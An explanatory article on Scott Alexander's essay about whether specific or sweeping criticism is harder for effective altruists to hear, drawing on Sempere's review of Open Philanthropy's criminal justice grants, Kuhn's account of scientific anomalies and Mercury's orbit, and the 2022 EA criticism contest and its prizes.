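# Scott Alexander's "Criticism of Criticism of Criticism" and the dispute over how effective altruists treat their critics

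## Alexander's argument that specific criticism hurts more than sweeping criticism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Many of them fund cheap health programmes in poor countries, and others work on animal welfare or on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They argue mainly on the EA Forum, a public site that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The movement overlaps with the rationalist community, which gathers around the website LessWrong and cares about reasoning well and about risks from AI. A commenter under the LessWrong post *EA cares too little for accuracy or what's really important* described the two as near inversions of each other, with effective altruists seeking the truth in order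 to do good and rationalists putting truth-seeking first and doing good a little behind it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has readers in both groups. In 2022 they voted a review of *The Anti-Politics Machine* into the final of his book review contest. The book, published by the anthropologist James Ferguson in 1990, is about a failed development scheme in Lesotho. Some effective altruists had also just announced a large cash prize for the best criticism of their movement. Alexander published his essay, "Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism", on 20 July 2022 with the review and the prize in mind. He wrote that he hated having to post attacks on effective altruism because he thought its members enjoyed criticism too much, not because they took it badly.

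### The accusation everyone expects

Alexander asked readers to treat "EA" as a variable, like X, because he thought the pattern held for other groups too. He observed that after an author describes a group as fond of criticism, the obvious next step, which he called a "narrative beat", is to reveal that the fondness is fake. The author then accuses the group of flattering critics who speak its language and ask for trivial changes, while ignoring or punishing anyone who questions its foundations.

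Alexander distrusted this accusation for two reasons. First, people would want to believe it at that point in the story whether or not it was true, so they should be more careful than usual before accepting it. Second, in his experience, effective altruists enjoyed it more than any other complaint, which is strange if it is supposed to threaten them.

The first reason is about probability. Testimony should change a listener's opinion only to the extent that people are more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. If writers make the same criticism of every group that invites criticism, hearing it again should barely change the listener's opinion.

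The charge that EA only pretends to welcome criticism can be predictable and still be true, as Zvi Mowshowitz argued in reply. Mowshowitz is a rationalist blogger who had recently attacked the prize contest at length, and Alexander (2022) printed his reply in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. Mowshowitz wrote that the charge is the expected next step for a reason, and that most groups in EA's position that make a show of welcoming criticism are faking. If that base rate is right, one should suspect EA of faking before any critic has spoken. Neither Mowshowitz nor Alexander offered a count of such groups, so readers have only the two men's impressions to compare. Alexander's caution is still good advice about how to hear the charge, but it gives no reason to think the charge is wrong.

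### Nods and anger among psychiatrists

Alexander drew a comparison with psychiatry, his own profession. He listed fourteen sessions from the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 annual meeting, which he had reported on. Most were about racism, gender bias or social justice within psychiatry, and one title referred to grabbing the "third rail" of race in clinical documentation. These are bold complaints, but he wrote that any psychiatrist at the conference would enthusiastically agree with them and perhaps add a story of their own.

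Alexander proposed instead asking psychiatrists why they prescribe esketamine, rather than racemic ketamine, for depression that has resisted other treatment. Ketamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms. Racemic ketamine, an old and cheap anaesthetic, is an equal mixture of both, while esketamine contains only one and is the version that American regulators approved for depression in 2019. Alexander wrote that a psychiatrist will take offence if the question hints that he has handed his thinking over to regulators and drug companies. He also suggested asking whether the older tricyclic antidepressants deserve a higher place in the treatment of depression. He thought the question most likely to start a fistfight was whether it is ethical to charge poor patients three-digit fees for missed appointments.

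These are all small points that don't challenge the foundations of psychiatry. Alexander thinks they cause anger because they are aimed at individual doctors. A critic who complains about racism accuses nobody in the room and asks for little beyond awareness, or perhaps a committee made up of other people. A critic who complains about esketamine is telling a particular doctor to learn about a drug that is "kind of scary" and could get him into trouble. Worse, the complaint implies that he is failing his patients while some other doctor is not.

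Mowshowitz accepted the observation but drew a different lesson from it. He wrote that the psychiatrists are "totally faking it" and that the same talks would turn up at another profession's conference with the name of the profession changed. He also said Alexander had left out the person who stands up at the meeting and sincerely questions psychiatry in general. Colleagues would give that person funny looks and find a way to ignore him.

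Alexander's comparison varies both how broad the criticism is and whether it implicates the listener. The criticism in the conference sessions is broad, familiar and safe to agree with, while the esketamine question is narrow and casts doubt on the listener's own prescriptions. But broad criticism can also be personal, as when a speaker tells the whole room that the diagnoses they hand out every day are worthless. And criticism about racism can be narrow, as when a speaker complains that the doctors at one clinic write harsher notes about their black patients. If Alexander's explanation is right, both speakers should get a hostile hearing, because criticism hurts when people have to answer for something, and narrow complaints usually put someone in that position.

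Alexander's comparison has stronger evidence on one side than the other. The session titles are on record, but the only evidence that specific criticism makes psychiatrists angry is his own account of how his colleagues react. That is some evidence, since he is a practising psychiatrist, but he describes no particular quarrel.

### A post about blind spots

Alexander then looked for the same contrast in effective altruism. His example of sweeping criticism, which he chose with visible reluctance, was Remmelt (2021), *Some blindspots in rationality and effective altruism*. The post, published on 21 March 2021, described what members of the two communities tend to notice and miss. It grew out of an email to the podcast host Julia Galef, who had discussed the economist Glen Weyl's complaints about effective altruism with a guest. Remmelt had read about 150 psychology papers on the subject and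 condensed 75 pages of explanation into seven. He argued that members of the two communities attend to the future more than the past, to the far more than the near, and to fixed structures more than processes. He also argued that they see people as independent individuals rather than as part of a web of relations, and describe the world as if they stood outside it. He thought that other communities could see what members miss because of these habits.

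Alexander summarised four of the points, on individualism, structures, objectivity and dualism, and said that he felt "less enlightened than preached at". He asked who had established that becoming less individualist was a better use of effort than becoming more individualist. Individualist countries seemed to him richer and better places to live, and he would not know how to make a movement more or less individualist even if he wanted to. He warned twice that he was probably being unfair.

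Remmelt granted that some of his claims were vague, but in the reply that Alexander printed, he called Alexander's depiction selective and a little frustrating. He said his distinctions were specific and consistent within the model he had built. In an update at the top of the post, he added that he had been sorting what effective altruists look at from what they overlook, so that they could learn where to listen to outsiders, and had not been telling them to become less individualist.

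Remmelt has a case when he objects to what Alexander selected from his post. The post includes a short list of judgements that Remmelt considered naive in hindsight. These include the philosopher Will MacAskill's claim that people can do a hundred times more good by giving to low-income countries, an estimate by animal charity researchers that each vegan leaflet saves 1.4 animals, and efforts by Centre for Effective Altruism staff to get local organisers everywhere to use methods that had worked in Oxford. Those are complaints about identifiable people and calculations, and Alexander mentioned none of them. Still, they fill only a few lines of a long and abstract post, and Remmelt did not argue for any of them in detail. He and Alexander also seem to mean different things by "specific". Remmelt meant that his categories were precise, while Alexander wanted to hear about a decision that somebody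 had got wrong.

### A review of $200 million in grants

Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, criticised a specific funding decision by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, since renamed Coefficient Giving. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022), posted on 16 June 2022, examined roughly $200 million that the funder gave to reform of American criminal justice between 2013 and 2021. In 2019 Open Philanthropy's staff had written that the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, were getting harder to beat. By Sempere's count, Open Philanthropy gave about half of the $200 million after that. This included $50 million in 2021 to set up the programme as a separate organisation, Just Impact.

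He wanted the price of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), that is, one year of life in full health. For reform of the whole prison system he guessed a range for each of six quantities and multiplied them together:

- 1.5 to 2.5 million prisoners at the start
- a cut of 25% to 75% in that number
- a loss of 0.2 to 6 QALYs for each year in prison
- reform arriving 5 to 50 years sooner than it otherwise would
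- a 1% to 10% chance of success
- between half and all of the credit going to the grants

Dividing a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion by the product gave a range of $1,300 to $290,000 per QALY. The same calculation gave $90 to $800 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and $160 to $2,700 for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. The ranges for prison reform and bed nets do not overlap, and Sempere based his case largely on that.

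Sempere first reported a mean of $76,000 per QALY for prison reform, which he found by computing the cost per QALY in each simulated outcome and averaging the results. Commenters objected that this is the wrong average. Suppose $1,000 buys either 1 QALY or 100, with equal odds. The cost per QALY is $1,000 in one case and $10 in the other, which averages $505. But one grant of each kind would together cost $2,000 and buy 101 QALYs, or about $20 each. The unlucky outcomes dominate the first average. On 22 June Sempere added the better figure, mean cost divided by mean QALYs, which came to $8,160. That is still some 33 times his figure for bed nets and 12 times his figure for cash. For a single outstanding campaign, such as closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, the mean fell from about $5,000 to $837, close to GiveDirectly's $690. The correction nearly overturned his verdict on the best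 individual campaigns, but not his verdict on systemic reform.

Sempere listed other weaknesses himself. His main model left out the public cost of prisons and the crimes released prisoners might commit, and he did not know the research on incarceration well. The results also depend heavily on guesses. A commenter who had worked on criminal justice reform, and who disclosed funding from Open Philanthropy, thought that reform might cost a quarter as much as Sempere assumed and succeed five times as often. The commenter quickly calculated that such numbers would make prison reform about as cost-effective as Sempere estimated global health to be.

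Open Philanthropy's staff had seen a draft, and one of them had encouraged Sempere to publish it. In their official reply, in the comments under the EA Forum copy of *A Critical Review*, they thanked him, disagreed on several points and defended the slow exit. They wrote that grantees had turned down larger grants for fear that the funder would suddenly change its mind, and that good programme officers would not join a funder that dropped causes overnight. They also hoped that Just Impact would raise much more money from other donors, as they had said in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, which announced the split.

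Sempere was suspicious of a jump in grants in 2019, just after the funder had publicly become less enthusiastic about the cause. The staff corrected him, explaining that they record the full amount of a multi-year grant in its first year and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere replied that this did not answer his question, because he still did not see why so many multi-year grants began in 2019.

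### Three differences between the two

Alexander said that he could not have guessed Sempere's conclusion but could have guessed Remmelt's, because nobody ever argues that people are less connected than they think. Neither claim is quite right. Chloe Cockburn, who ran Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme, had said in a 2020 interview that the funder itself estimated the programme did about a quarter as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Anyone who had followed the funder could have guessed the direction of Sempere's conclusion, if not the size of the gap. Alexander had also just provided a counterexample to his claim about Remmelt by wondering whether the movement should become more individualist.

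Alexander is more convincing about status. He could name several people who stood to gain or lose from Sempere's argument but nobody who stood to lose from Remmelt's, and the comments under *A Critical Review* support him. A person who had worked with the criminal justice team for about four months objected that Sempere had mixed "speculative personal attacks" with fair questions about cost. Asked for an example, another commenter cited Sempere's remark that Cockburn's relative lack of quantitative inclination may have led to worse grants. Sempere answered that the team's virtues and flaws mattered more because it managed millions, and that he had waited about three months before publishing his views. Sempere also had something to lose. Ozzie Gooen, who had given feedback on the draft, called Open Philanthropy a very intimidating target because many of the people able to evaluate it expect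 to want its money one day.

The last difference was in what each critic recommended. Sempere's argument implied that Open Philanthropy should cancel the programme, but Open Philanthropy had already parted with it, as Alexander acknowledged. Sempere's remaining advice was about procedure. He suggested paying outsiders to criticise a big new programme before the money goes out, and letting trusted advisers bet against the funder's own judgement. A funder could adopt either within a year. Remmelt wanted his readers to listen to other communities without translating everything into the readers' own terms, and it is hard to tell when someone has finished doing that.

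Alexander concluded that specific criticism challenges people in power more than sweeping criticism does, contrary to the familiar accusation that they prefer specific criticism because it is less challenging. He added that sweeping criticism can still be useful and that specific criticism is not always good.

### How far two cases reach

Alexander found his second case by asking what the movement's equivalent of the esketamine question might be. This can turn up a useful illustration, but it is a poor way to estimate how often something happens because the search stops at the first case that fits. Two hand-picked posts and an analogy from another profession can show that a narrow complaint sometimes upsets people more than a broad one. Testing whether it usually does would require collecting many critiques without knowing how readers had received them, sorting them by breadth, and only then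 looking at the reactions. The two posts also differ in much besides breadth. For example, only one concerned $200 million and a funder on whom many of the readers depended.

The reactions are ambiguous too. Alexander admitted that he had to allow for the movement's usual politeness to see that Sempere had upset people, and he counted "nitpicking all the math" among the signs. But the nitpicking uncovered an error, and fixing it cut Sempere's average to about a ninth, so some of what looks like defensiveness was correction. This could also support Alexander's argument, since readers could find the error only because Sempere had given numbers. But it does mean that the amount of pushback is a bad measure of how much a criticism hurt, and a worse measure of how much it helped.

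Some readers took the essay to mean that effective altruists are hypocrites who only pretend to want criticism, and who invite the sweeping kind to escape the specific kind. Alexander rejected this reading in *Highlights From The Comments*, writing that it still reasoned from narrative beats instead of evidence. Some organisations do want to know what they are doing wrong, and his impression was that effective altruists do too. Wanting to know does not oblige them to agree with every critic, just as a pastor who asks for comments on his services need not agree that there is no God. Alexander's remaining claim is narrower than the jokes at the start of the essay suggest. It is about which criticism people find hard to hear, and this may be as hard for sincere people as for hypocrites.

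Thomas Woodside posted a link to the essay on the EA Forum when it came out, then took it down after another user pointed to a comment in which Alexander said he would rather not see it there. On 4 August a member of Open Philanthropy's staff posted a new link with Alexander's permission. ClaireZabel (2022), in *[Linkpost] Criticism of Criticism of Criticism, ACX*, quoted the three differences at length and noted that she had played no part in the criminal justice programme. Her post earned 69 karma. Alexander apologised in the comments for the mixed messages and said he had changed his mind after talking to her. Seven of the eight comments were about whether he had agreed to the repost. In the other, Stefan Schubert called the essay important and said it belonged on the forum.

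## Whether small complaints can correct a movement's basic assumptions

Sempere's review took the movement's aims for granted, and it is hard to see how complaints of that kind could expose a mistake in the aims themselves. Alexander raised this problem in the last part of his essay and at first said only that he didn't know the answer. He then borrowed one from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made "paradigm" a common word. A paradigm, for Kuhn, is roughly the framework of theories, methods and model problems that scientists in a field share. Alexander's argument goes like this:

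1. Nobody can find a new framework by heading straight for it, because nobody knows in advance where it lies.
2. New frameworks appear after anomalies (results that the old one can't explain) have piled up.
3. Anomalies are precise. The most important one for Newton's theory of gravity was an error of about forty arc-seconds per century in the orbit of Mercury.
4. A movement that may need new foundations should therefore keep exact records of its bad decisions. A hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal a common fault.
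5. If the movement rewards sweeping criticism before then, it will get preaching.

Alexander reached the last step by elimination. Critics can't preach the new framework's principles, because nobody has them yet, or the old framework's workable ideas, because the movement already acts on them. That leaves ideas that the old framework approves of but that nobody has acted on, because they are vague, impossible or not worth doing. Alexander assumes too generously that a movement has already used all its workable ideas. Sempere's suggestion of paying outsiders to criticise big programmes in advance, for example, was workable, and he made it because he thought the funder should do more of it.

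Alexander argued that the two phases of a scientific revolution call for different virtues. While people wait for a new framework, they should look for anomalies. Once a specific rival exists, they should be willing to change their minds and join it. He thought outsiders confuse the two phases because they usually hear of a revolution late, when the establishment is resisting a theory that already exists. He wrote that anyone who can't name the new programme is still in the first phase and should be recording anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury.

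### What moved Einstein

Many readers objected to the physics. In a comment that Alexander printed in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, one said that Einstein found his theory through a sense of inelegance, and that Mercury's orbit only helped him convince other scientists. Another said that astronomers had already attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, and that Einstein worked from thought experiments and looked for supporting results afterwards.

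The unseen planet was a respectable idea because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 where Urbain Le Verrier calculated that it should be. As Sheehan and Misch recount, he later applied the same reasoning to Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, but 43 arc-seconds per century (about an eightieth of a degree) faster than Newton's theory predicts. To explain this, Le Verrier proposed a planet or a ring of debris inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody found the planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, though *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) notes that the search for it partly motivated eclipse expeditions as late as 1908.

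Others tried to adjust Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. According to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024), the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would also account for the unexplained 43 arc-seconds. The anomaly was precisely measured, but either a new planet or a tiny correction to the law could explain it, and for half a century it led nobody to a new framework.

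Kuhn would not have chosen Mercury as an example. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962), he wrote that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of the discrepancy in Mercury's motion, which disappeared "after a crisis that it had had no role in creating". He also thought scientists were often right to wait when a theory didn't match observations. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes nearest to the Earth, until Alexis Clairaut showed in 1750 that mathematicians had applied the theory wrongly. Kuhn thought an anomaly usually needs something more to cause a crisis, such as a clash with a basic principle. His example was the trouble physicists had with the ether, the medium they believed carried light, which would have supported Alexander's argument better than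 Mercury.

Einstein started from a conflict between theories, according to the historian of physics John Norton in *Einstein for Everyone*. Newton's theory implies that if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at the same instant, but under Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity, distant places don't share a single "same instant". Other physicists thought a small repair would do, such as letting gravity travel at the speed of light. In 1907 Einstein noticed that in the repaired theories, a body moving sideways falls slightly more slowly than one dropped straight down. He rejected the repairs because of this difference, though it was much too small to measure. He then imagined a physicist in a box being pulled through empty space at a steadily increasing speed. Everything the physicist lets go of falls to the floor at the same rate, as it would under gravity, and Einstein built on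 that likeness.

The commenters were right about what drove Einstein, but he also had Mercury in mind from early on. *Einstein and Hilbert* quotes a letter from Christmas 1907, three weeks after he submitted his first paper on the subject, in which he already hoped to explain Mercury's perihelion. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the new theory on it. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reconstructs the calculation from the surviving manuscript. Their first answer was 1,821 arc-seconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. With the correct mass, the draft theory gave 18, less than half of what they needed.

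Einstein didn't mention the 18-arcsecond result and kept working on the draft theory, which Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational. He abandoned it in the autumn of 1915, after he found that it also failed for rotating systems. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, argues that Einstein saw the two failures as connected. His final theory gave 43 arcseconds, and he listed the earlier result of 18 among his reasons for dropping the draft.

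Mercury's orbit therefore contributed more to the rejection of Einstein's draft than to the rejection of Newton's theory. This leaves Alexander with the smaller claim that precisely measured failures help people choose between new frameworks once they have some. That is still a good reason to record such failures early. Kuhn also supports Alexander on the second phase, because Kuhn held that scientists don't give up one framework until they have another.

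The history doesn't support leaving the foundations alone in the meantime. One of the complaints that Alexander said didn't count as anomalies was that "action at a distance doesn't feel scientific enough". He treats criticism of foundations as if it had to be vague, but Einstein began with a specific complaint about action at a distance, which was that it contradicted another theory he had good reason to believe.

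### What would count as an anomaly

Alexander himself had doubts about the comparison. He wasn't sure it was meaningful to say EA needs another paradigm, because the discussion mixes up scientific theories, ideologies and methods for producing change.

 

Checking also works differently in the two cases. Old and new theories of gravity had to match the same orbit, whereas Sempere judged prison reform by the movement's own measure, the cost of a year of healthy life. A hundred reviews like his could show that funders leave weak programmes too slowly or trust their own guesses too much, but not that healthy life per dollar is the wrong measure, because all of them would rely on it. To show that, a critic needs cases where the measure leads to conclusions that its own users can't accept.

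### What a general complaint leaves out

The anonymous reviewer of *The Anti-Politics Machine* thought Alexander had missed the point of general critiques of aid. In a reply printed in *Highlights From The Comments*, the reviewer said the book is standard reading for graduate students in development economics, who study past failures to avoid repeating them. For example, the reviewer said, people new to randomised trials easily mistake a trial's result for the whole truth about a programme, and can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The reviewer thought these critiques were already the kind Alexander wanted, and that he was too far from development work to see how people use them.

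After rereading the essay, the reviewer called this first reaction "somewhat defensive" and offered a more conciliatory explanation. Development economists often have particular failures in mind, such as World Bank projects in Lesotho in the 1970s, but they state only the lesson because a general audience doesn't know the cases. Including all the background would turn a forum post into a technical book of several hundred pages. The reviewer admitted finding many of these arguments dumb before learning the context in graduate courses. Alexander wrote that he agreed with all of this.

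That concession matters because a movement that pays for general complaints may get more than preaching if those complaints can summarise anomalies that specialists have already collected. But an outsider can't easily tell such a summary from a platitude, since the same sentence about culture or individualism could be either. Critics can help by describing one case in full, as the reviewer did with Lesotho, and readers can ask for such a case before they dismiss a complaint.

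### Noticing an objection and answering it

Another commenter, Alex, listed sweeping objections that he thought effective altruists had not embraced, including that aid props up violent or corrupt governments and that it reflects the priorities of donors instead of recipients. Alexander agreed that these were good examples to some degree. But he said people had discussed them "a zillion times", and that anyone who still supports EA must disagree with them or have some argument against them. He suggested that specific criticisms may be more useful partly because they are more likely to be new. His answer weakens his earlier picture of effective altruists nodding along to sweeping criticisms, since they reject these ones.

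Alexander had defended the rationalists in a similar way five years earlier, in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), where he argued that people have probably already heard any well-known criticism of themselves. He thought economists had invented many of the stock complaints about economics. Rationalists likewise knew that earlier attempts to remake society by reason had ended in disaster, and he had reviewed books about them. The skulls in the title are those of the people who made these attempts. He expected rationalists to make terrible mistakes too, but different ones from their predecessors.

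Some of Alexander's evidence was about what rationalists do, such as the public lists of past mistakes that many of them keep. Much of it was only about what they have discussed and know about, a distinction drawn by a commenter named nelshoy. Alexander partly allowed for this when he mentioned mistakes that people can't avoid even by knowing about them and compensating. The reviewer of *The Anti-Politics Machine* made the same point about development economists, who are "aware of the skulls" and still regularly fail to avoid them.

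A movement that knows about an objection has answered it only if it has explained why the objection fails or changed what its members do. Having discussed the objection many times doesn't show that the movement has done either. Nor does the fact that the remaining members are unconvinced, because people who found the objection convincing may have left or never joined.

The two objections on Alex's list also need different answers. Whether aid props up a bad government depends largely on facts about each programme, such as who handles the money and what the government would otherwise have paid for. The other objection is about whose priorities should count, which evidence about health can't settle. Giving people cash partly answers it, because they decide how to spend the money. But a donor who chooses bed nets over cash because nets buy more healthy life per dollar is again putting the donor's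 priority first, and should explain why to the objector.

### EA judo

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2022) described another way of dealing with objections, which he called "EA judo", in notes on effective altruism that later won a prize in the movement's criticism contest. Suppose a critic says that bed nets are a mistake because economic growth would help poor people more. An effective altruist can reply that this is a claim about how to do the most good, which is what the movement wants to find out, and ask for the evidence. The critic meant to attack effective altruism but ends up taking part in it. Nielsen thought at least half of the outside criticism he had heard was of this kind.

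He found this one of the movement's most attractive features and compared it to the way scientists improve their answers. The reply is fair when the critic shares the movement's aim and disputes only the means, as Sempere does in his review, provided that good evidence would really change what the movement does.

Asking critics for evidence works less well when they doubt that the movement's institutions can carry out its aim, because those same institutions would judge the evidence. Nielsen compared this reply to communists saying that each failed state wasn't truly communist. They may be right once, but if the failures continue, something is wrong with the principles, because being workable is part of what makes a principle good. This is the best case for Alexander's hundred complaints, since enough practical failures could count against the movement's foundations if somebody considers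 them together instead of excusing each one.

The reply also fails against someone who rejects the aim. Nielsen objected to making "the most good" a guide to one's whole life. He described people who were miserable because they counted every dinner as a fraction of a life they could have saved, and who then made exceptions for having children or buying ice cream. He thought people should care for their children because they are their children, whether or not it helps them do more good. A commenter on the EA Forum answered that few members still lived that way, because it made people miserable and the resulting burnout greatly reduced their long-term impact. The point about burnout is judo again, because it defends happiness as a means to impact. Another commenter saw the problem and joked about buying "anti-burnout icecream". Nielsen's complaint is about foundations, but he supports it with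 particular cases in which the principle's own followers can't live by it.

### Influence that leaves no trace

Gavin Leech, one of the contest's judges, suggested that fundamental criticism works too slowly for anyone to notice. In his account, readers are unmoved at the time, but the criticism slightly changes how much weight they give to things, so they attend to the problem a moment longer when it comes up in their own lives. After about three years they are different people, but they don't remember the original post or feel grateful to its author. His favourite example was a 2012 argument between some Marxists and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the movement. He wrote that the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have believed.

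If Leech is right, Alexander's evidence misses most of what sweeping criticism does, because he looked at how people reacted soon after reading it. But a criticism that changes people without leaving a trace looks the same as one that does nothing. The 2012 argument doesn't settle the matter, since much else happened to both sides afterwards and they might have converged anyway. A better test would be to give a critique to a random half of a large group and compare the two halves' views three years later. Even then, readers could pass the ideas on to the other half in the meantime, which would hide some of the effect.

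## What the 2022 criticism contest rewarded

Leech formed his view after reading 170 entries to the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, in which effective altruists paid $120,000 for critical work on their own movement. (Red teaming means looking for the strongest reasonable case against a plan or claim, whatever one believes.) The contest is useful evidence because the organisers said in advance what they wanted and then had to choose among several hundred entries. But it had no control group, so nobody knows what critics would have written that summer without the money, or which entries a different panel would have picked.

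### What the organisers asked for

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) published the contest rules on 1 June in *Announcing a contest*. They thought good criticism was in short supply because it is often thankless, and that charities need it more than companies do, since a company that stops being useful eventually fails and a charity may not. They promised $100,000 in prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and said they might award another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which failed that November.

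The organisers wanted judges to ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. Becoming much more or less confident of a belief counted as a change of mind. They also listed seven qualities that judges would look for:

- critical: the author questions some part of the movement's theory or practice, even if the author ends up mostly agreeing with it
- important: the issue affects how much good the movement can do
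- constructive and action-relevant: where possible, the author recommends a realistic action or change of belief
- transparent and legible: readers can see how the author reached the conclusion and can easily argue with it
- aware: the author has looked for existing replies
- novel: the arguments are new, or the author puts old ones in a new way
- focused: the author deals with a few particular texts, choices or claims

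No entry had to have all seven. At least two judges would read each entry, nobody could veto a winner, and judges would step aside when they had a conflict of interest. Most of the thirteen original judges worked for organizations in the movement or sat on their boards. Four worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board, and another was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy.

### What Mowshowitz heard

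Mowshowitz entered a long essay attacking the contest itself. He thought the organisers wanted criticism of the movement's tactics, and perhaps its strategy, but not of the framework behind them. He summed up that framework in 21 assumptions, which he said the contest took for granted. For example:

- utilitarianism is right, and the alternatives are mistakes
- suffering is what is bad, and happiness is what is good
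- people should concentrate on what they can see and measure
- nobody should value their own family above strangers
- effective altruists should protect the movement's reputation

He strongly disagreed with most of the 21, but he liked some others, including the emphasis on doing what works and on preventing human extinction.

Much of the essay is a close reading of the rules. Mowshowitz asked why judges should also check whether an entry was focused or novel if it had already changed their minds. He imagined two teachers setting a report. One demands a particular font and margins and takes off marks for mistakes. The other wants a well-argued position and mentions that it will probably take four or five pages. Mowshowitz thought the organisers should have followed the second teacher's approach, but had written rules like the first teacher's.

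Of the seven qualities, he objected most to "constructive." He could see how the other six might help an author change someone's mind, but he thought people often use the demand for solutions to keep critics quiet, as when a boss won't hear about a problem from anyone who can't fix it. Finding out where a plan will fail is a different job from fixing it, and a critic who concludes that the movement should stop doing something may have no solution to offer.

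The organisers had written that it was fine just to point out a problem. Mowshowitz knew this and conceded that a literal reader could reject many of his interpretations, but he argued that people respond to the "vibe" of an announcement as well as its words. His main evidence was his own reaction, which is weak support for a claim about other people's.

A commenter on the EA Forum complained that Mowshowitz had said he disagreed with principles such as selflessness without explaining why, so even a willing reader had no argument to be persuaded by. Mowshowitz replied that he would never have finished the post if he had explained every disagreement. That is a reasonable excuse for one essay, but it means he described the missing criticism without supplying much of it.

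### A church that asks for criticism

Kronopath, a reader whose comment Alexander printed in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, read the rules as Mowshowitz had and for the same reasons decided not to enter. Kronopath imagined the Catholic Church holding an essay contest about its own sins, with small print implying that cardinals would judge the entries by the teachings of Jesus. Anyone who thought those teachings were wrong, or that the Church had misread them, would not enter.

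Alexander answered with the example of a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key, speaks too softly or never provides enough food at the picnic. Someone tells him instead that there is no God. Alexander agreed that pastors should want to know if God doesn't exist. But he thought this pastor could fairly reply that he had been looking for another kind of criticism, provided he had said so beforehand and had already thought responsibly about whether God exists.

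Those conditions are sensible, but the contest doesn't clearly meet them. Vaintrob and her co-organisers told people that they were welcome to criticise effective altruism broadly, suggested moral questions as a possible subject, and offered $100,000 for work that would change the movement's direction. Those terms invited criticism even from people who reject the movement's basic beliefs. Alexander admitted that he hadn't checked exactly what the organisers wanted, and said only that he was prepared to accept it if they wanted some kinds of criticism and not others.

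GiveWell behaved more like Alexander's pastor when, in September 2022, it announced a contest only for critiques of its existing cost-effectiveness analyses. Isabel Arjmand, who worked on special projects there, explained that GiveWell wanted entries that its staff could evaluate easily and that were likely to affect upcoming funding decisions. It paid $99,500 for 49 entries. GiveWell expected the results to move some money between programmes but probably not to add or remove any recommended charity. A contest this narrow should be expected to produce modest changes, and GiveWell had been open about its scope.

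### The winners

The organisers of the larger contest received 341 submissions. They disqualified about 45, mostly for being written too early, and about 60 became finalists. Judges cast nearly 800 votes, or a little over two per submission. Thirty-one entries won a total of $120,000, but nobody won the extra $100,000.

Alex Bates won the largest prize, $25,000, for two related entries. He rebuilt the model GiveWell uses to compare charities and criticised it for lacking an uncertainty analysis, which would show how much the results might change if the inputs were wrong. The judges admired the work but weren't sure GiveWell should recommend different charities because of it.

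Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an influential forecast of when AI might match human abilities. Cotra had used the computation done by brains and by evolution to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would keep improving with more computing power. She also questioned whether evolution sets an upper limit on how hard such an AI is to build, because nobody knows how to specify a range of designs that contains a successful one and is small enough to search.

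Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for an essay on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. Gloor started from the person making the decision, whereas philosophers usually start by asking which outcomes are objectively best. He argued that everyone is bound by a minimal morality, roughly "don't be a jerk", and that people may largely choose for themselves what to do beyond it.

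Seven runners-up won $5,000 each. They included Sempere, for his review of the criminal justice grants, and Nielsen, for the notes in which he described "EA judo". Another was an anonymous author who had listed years of understaffing and poor communication at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which employed several of the judges. The judges with a conflict of interest stepped aside, and the others still gave the criticism a prize. That counts against the suspicion that a panel of insiders would protect their own employers. The judges might still have protected beliefs they all shared, which stepping aside can't prevent.

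### What one correction was worth

The clearest practical effect came from an entry that won only $1,000. GiveWell had assumed that children who take deworming pills go on to earn a little more for forty years, and that this gain stays constant. McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, noticed that the main study, which surveyed Kenyan participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, had measured smaller gains over time. They estimated that the gain shrank by 12% a year, which would cut the total benefit by 60%.

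Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that GiveWell had paid too little attention to this but thought the critics' estimate was too high. The critics had started from the average gain across the three surveys, but if the gain really shrinks over time, it must start above that average. The surveys were also imprecise enough that the decline might be due to chance. Cohen guessed that the right correction was 10% to 30%. He wrote that if GiveWell had made this correction in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million.

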